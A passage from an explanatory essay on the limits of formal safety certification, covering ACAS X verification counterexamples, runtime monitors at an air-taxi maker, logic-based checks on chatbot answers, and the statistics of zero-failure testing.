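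### What has been proved about ACAS X

TCAS follows fixed rules about distances and closing times. ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xa, instead handles uncertainty by modelling an encounter as a Markov decision process, with probabilities that each aircraft will climb, descend or turn. A program works out in advance which order best prevents a near collision in each situation and, as a lower priority, disturbs the pilots least. It stores the results as scores in a large table, which the aircraft's computer consults during flight.

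The current positions are uncertain too. TCAS can't measure the direction to another aircraft precisely enough to tell which way it is flying. ACAS X also uses the position and velocity that other aircraft broadcast from GPS, if their transponders work. To handle the remaining uncertainty, a computer with such a table can look up the scores for several possible positions, weight each by its probability, and choose the order with the best average.

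Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that another aircraft is slightly above and a 20 per cent chance that it is slightly below. Descending leads to a near collision in 1 per cent of cases if the other aircraft is above and 30 per cent if it is below. These figures are reversed for climbing. The average risk is then 6.8 per cent for descending and 24.2 per cent for climbing, so the computer should order a descent. A gate that required an order to be safe in both possible positions would block both orders. Giving no order may be the most dangerous choice, because the two aircraft keep moving.

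Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, checked a version of the table against proven safety conditions. They defined a near collision as two aircraft coming within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically at the same time. For each order, they worked out a *safe region*, the set of positions and speeds from which the order prevents a near collision if the pilot follows it. They proved the regions safe with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine software and motion, and then compared them with all 648.6 billion points in the table.

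Assuming the pilot reacts after three seconds, at 97.7 per cent of the points either the table's order was provably safe or no available order was. At the remaining 2.3 per cent, about 15 billion points, the table gave an order that might lead to a near collision even though a provably safe one was available.

In one of these counterexamples, the order itself creates the danger. Two aircraft are 4,000 ft apart horizontally and approaching each other at 180 ft per second. One is climbing at 3,000 ft per minute, and the other is 1,200 ft higher and descending at the same rate. If both continue, they will be about 1,000 ft apart vertically when they meet. But the climbing pilot receives the table's order not to climb and levels off after gaining about 155 ft. The other aircraft descends 1,111 ft in the 22 seconds before they meet, and they pass about 67 ft apart. The proof helped to find this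 error before the system entered service. Jeannin and colleagues traced it largely to an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet, which the designers began to improve.

The proof holds only if the positions and speeds of both aircraft are known exactly, whereas a real system has to handle measurement error. It also requires that neither aircraft turns, that the other aircraft keeps a constant speed and rate of climb, and that the pilot complies within a given time and firmly enough. Some of the counterexamples are false alarms, because in the model the pilot follows the first order forever, while ACAS X may correct it a few seconds later. The comparison covered only the points stored in the table, but in flight the computer often uses values between them.

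In *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022) argue that earlier analyses assumed such restricted manoeuvres by the other aircraft that their guarantees covered few real situations. They model the encounter as a game and prove conditions under which a pilot always has a manoeuvre that prevents a collision. Their proof covers a wider range of situations, but it doesn't by itself show that ACAS X will order that manoeuvre.

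None of this has been tested in ordinary use. Engineers completed the standard for ACAS Xa in 2018, but at the time of the NTSB's report no aircraft was using it in service. Boeing and Airbus didn't want to install a system they couldn't certify in Europe, where approval came only in March 2025. US airlines still don't have to switch. Simulations based on real encounters suggest that ACAS Xa improves safety by 20 per cent and reduces alerts by 65 per cent.

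### Monitors at an air taxi company

Baumeister and colleagues worked for about three years with Volocopter, a company that developed electric air taxis, to try formal monitors on an aircraft that was still changing. They used a system called RTLola. Engineers write a formal specification of what the aircraft's data should look like, and RTLola generates the core of the monitor from it. They can apply the same specification to recorded flights, ground tests and live data in the air.

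The specification hardly needed to change during development, but the aircraft's hardware and software changed often, and each test environment supplied its data differently. The researchers therefore connected the monitor to the aircraft and test environments through a separate layer that they could adapt without changing the monitor itself.

This finding is about engineering effort and doesn't establish how many faults the monitors catch, but it does show where premises are likely to fail in practice. Suppose a specification requires the battery to stay below 60 °C, and a new sensor reports the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. A harmless 25 °C arrives as 77, and the monitor raises a false alarm. If the old sensor reported Fahrenheit and the new one reports Celsius, a limit of 140 would let the battery reach 140 °C without a warning. In both cases the specification and the monitor's core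 would be correct, but the layer that connects them to the aircraft would not. Anyone who replaces a sensor therefore has to test that layer again, even if the specification stays the same.

### Software agents and translations into logic

The studies of software agents discussed so far include no comparable record of use, because their proof gates, guards and probes ran in simulators, prepared file systems or test cases the researchers wrote.

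Companies can already buy logical checks for language models. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks translate a company's written rules and a chatbot's answer into logic, then test whether the answer agrees with the rules. The logical test is exact, so the main risk lies in the translation. For example, a rule might say that "employees may take parental leave after one year of full-time work", and a chatbot might tell someone who has worked half-time for two years that they qualify. Whether the chatbot is right depends on whether two half-time years count as one full-time year, which a solver cannot determine.

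Translating the same text several times and comparing the results can reveal such ambiguity. If the translations disagree, the system can abstain by reporting the ambiguity and asking for clarification. But agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because similar language models may misread a sentence in the same way. A person who knows the company's rules still has to check the translation of the rules themselves.

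The reported accuracy of such a service also depends on who measured it and how. Suppose a vendor tests 1,000 answers, and the service reports 300 as ambiguous and gives a wrong verdict on 7 of the other 700. The vendor could truthfully advertise 99 per cent accuracy by counting only those 700, although only 69.3 per cent of all the answers received a correct verdict. If the vendor also chose the test questions and wrote the rules for them, a customer with badly written rules should expect more ambiguous answers and probably more errors. An independent test would need questions from real users and people outside the company to decide the right answers.

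### What zero failures prove

Suppose an agent or an aircraft comes through a test without a single failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failure in n independent cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 per cent. For large n, the limit is close to 3/n.

| Independent cases without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
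|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 600 | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A system that handles 600 test cases without a failure may still fail once in 200 cases, because a system with that failure rate would pass the whole test about one time in twenty.

Repeating the same cases does not lower the limit. Suppose the 600 cases are 60 situations that the researchers ran ten times each. If the system behaves the same way every time, they have learned about only 60 situations, and the limit is 4.9 per cent. If its behaviour varies between runs, as a language model's often does, the repetitions show how reliable it is in those 60 situations but add almost nothing about situations outside the test.

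Cases from ordinary use can also be less independent than they look. An agent may make 10,000 bookings a week, but a change to one hotel chain's website can make hundreds of them fail together. The limit on the failure rate also applies only to conditions like those in the test. Wu and colleagues' payment guardrail blocked all 60 attacks they wrote for it, but those attacks were not a random sample of real ones, so the result cannot be used to set a limit on the failure rate in use.

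The same arithmetic applies to Auto GCAS. If it had been needed 11 times and had saved the aircraft every time, we could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that it succeeds in at least 76 per cent of such emergencies, which is far from proving a 98 per cent success rate.

Testing for rare accidents takes a very large number of flight hours. US light aircraft and other general aviation had 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours in 2019, according to LeClair and colleagues. To show that a new system brings the rate below that, a fleet would have to fly about 306,000 hours without a fatal accident, or 5,000 times as long as the test flights. In commercial aviation, a failure counts as "extremely improbable" only if it happens no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Confirming that by flying would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or 20,000 years for a fleet of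 600 aircraft that each flew 250 hours a year.

Testing the premises can be much quicker. About half of the helicopter flights near Washington broke the altitude limit, so checking ten randomly chosen flights would have had a 99.9 per cent chance of revealing the problem. This is a strong practical argument for declaring a certificate's premises. Engineers can't directly measure a collision rate of one in a billion, but they can measure altimeter errors, braking distances or undeclared fees on every trip and then calculate the effect on safety. This still requires somebody to list the premise and somebody to look at the data.

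### What a field test has to report

A field test of certified decisions would be convincing if it reported the following:

- How the testers chose the cases and how many of them were independent. Repeated runs, and cases that share an aircraft, a site or a software version, need separate counts.
- How often the system acted, and how often it did so without need, both per hour and per flight or task. The count of pilots saved by Auto GCAS covers only the successes.
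- Every accident that happened while the system was silent, overridden or switched off. The collision near Washington would not appear in a list of TCAS malfunctions, because TCAS did what its designers intended.
- The source of each premise, the error that the rules permit, the error measured in use, and the total if several errors point the same way.
- Who judged the outcomes, and by what rule. For a save, somebody has to decide whether the pilot would have recovered alone, and the rule for this should be fixed before the test begins.
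- What changed during the test. After a software update or a new sensor, earlier cases count as evidence only for the parts that stayed the same.
- What happened to similar aircraft or agents without the system over the same period. If accidents fell equally in both groups, better training or quieter traffic may explain the improvement.
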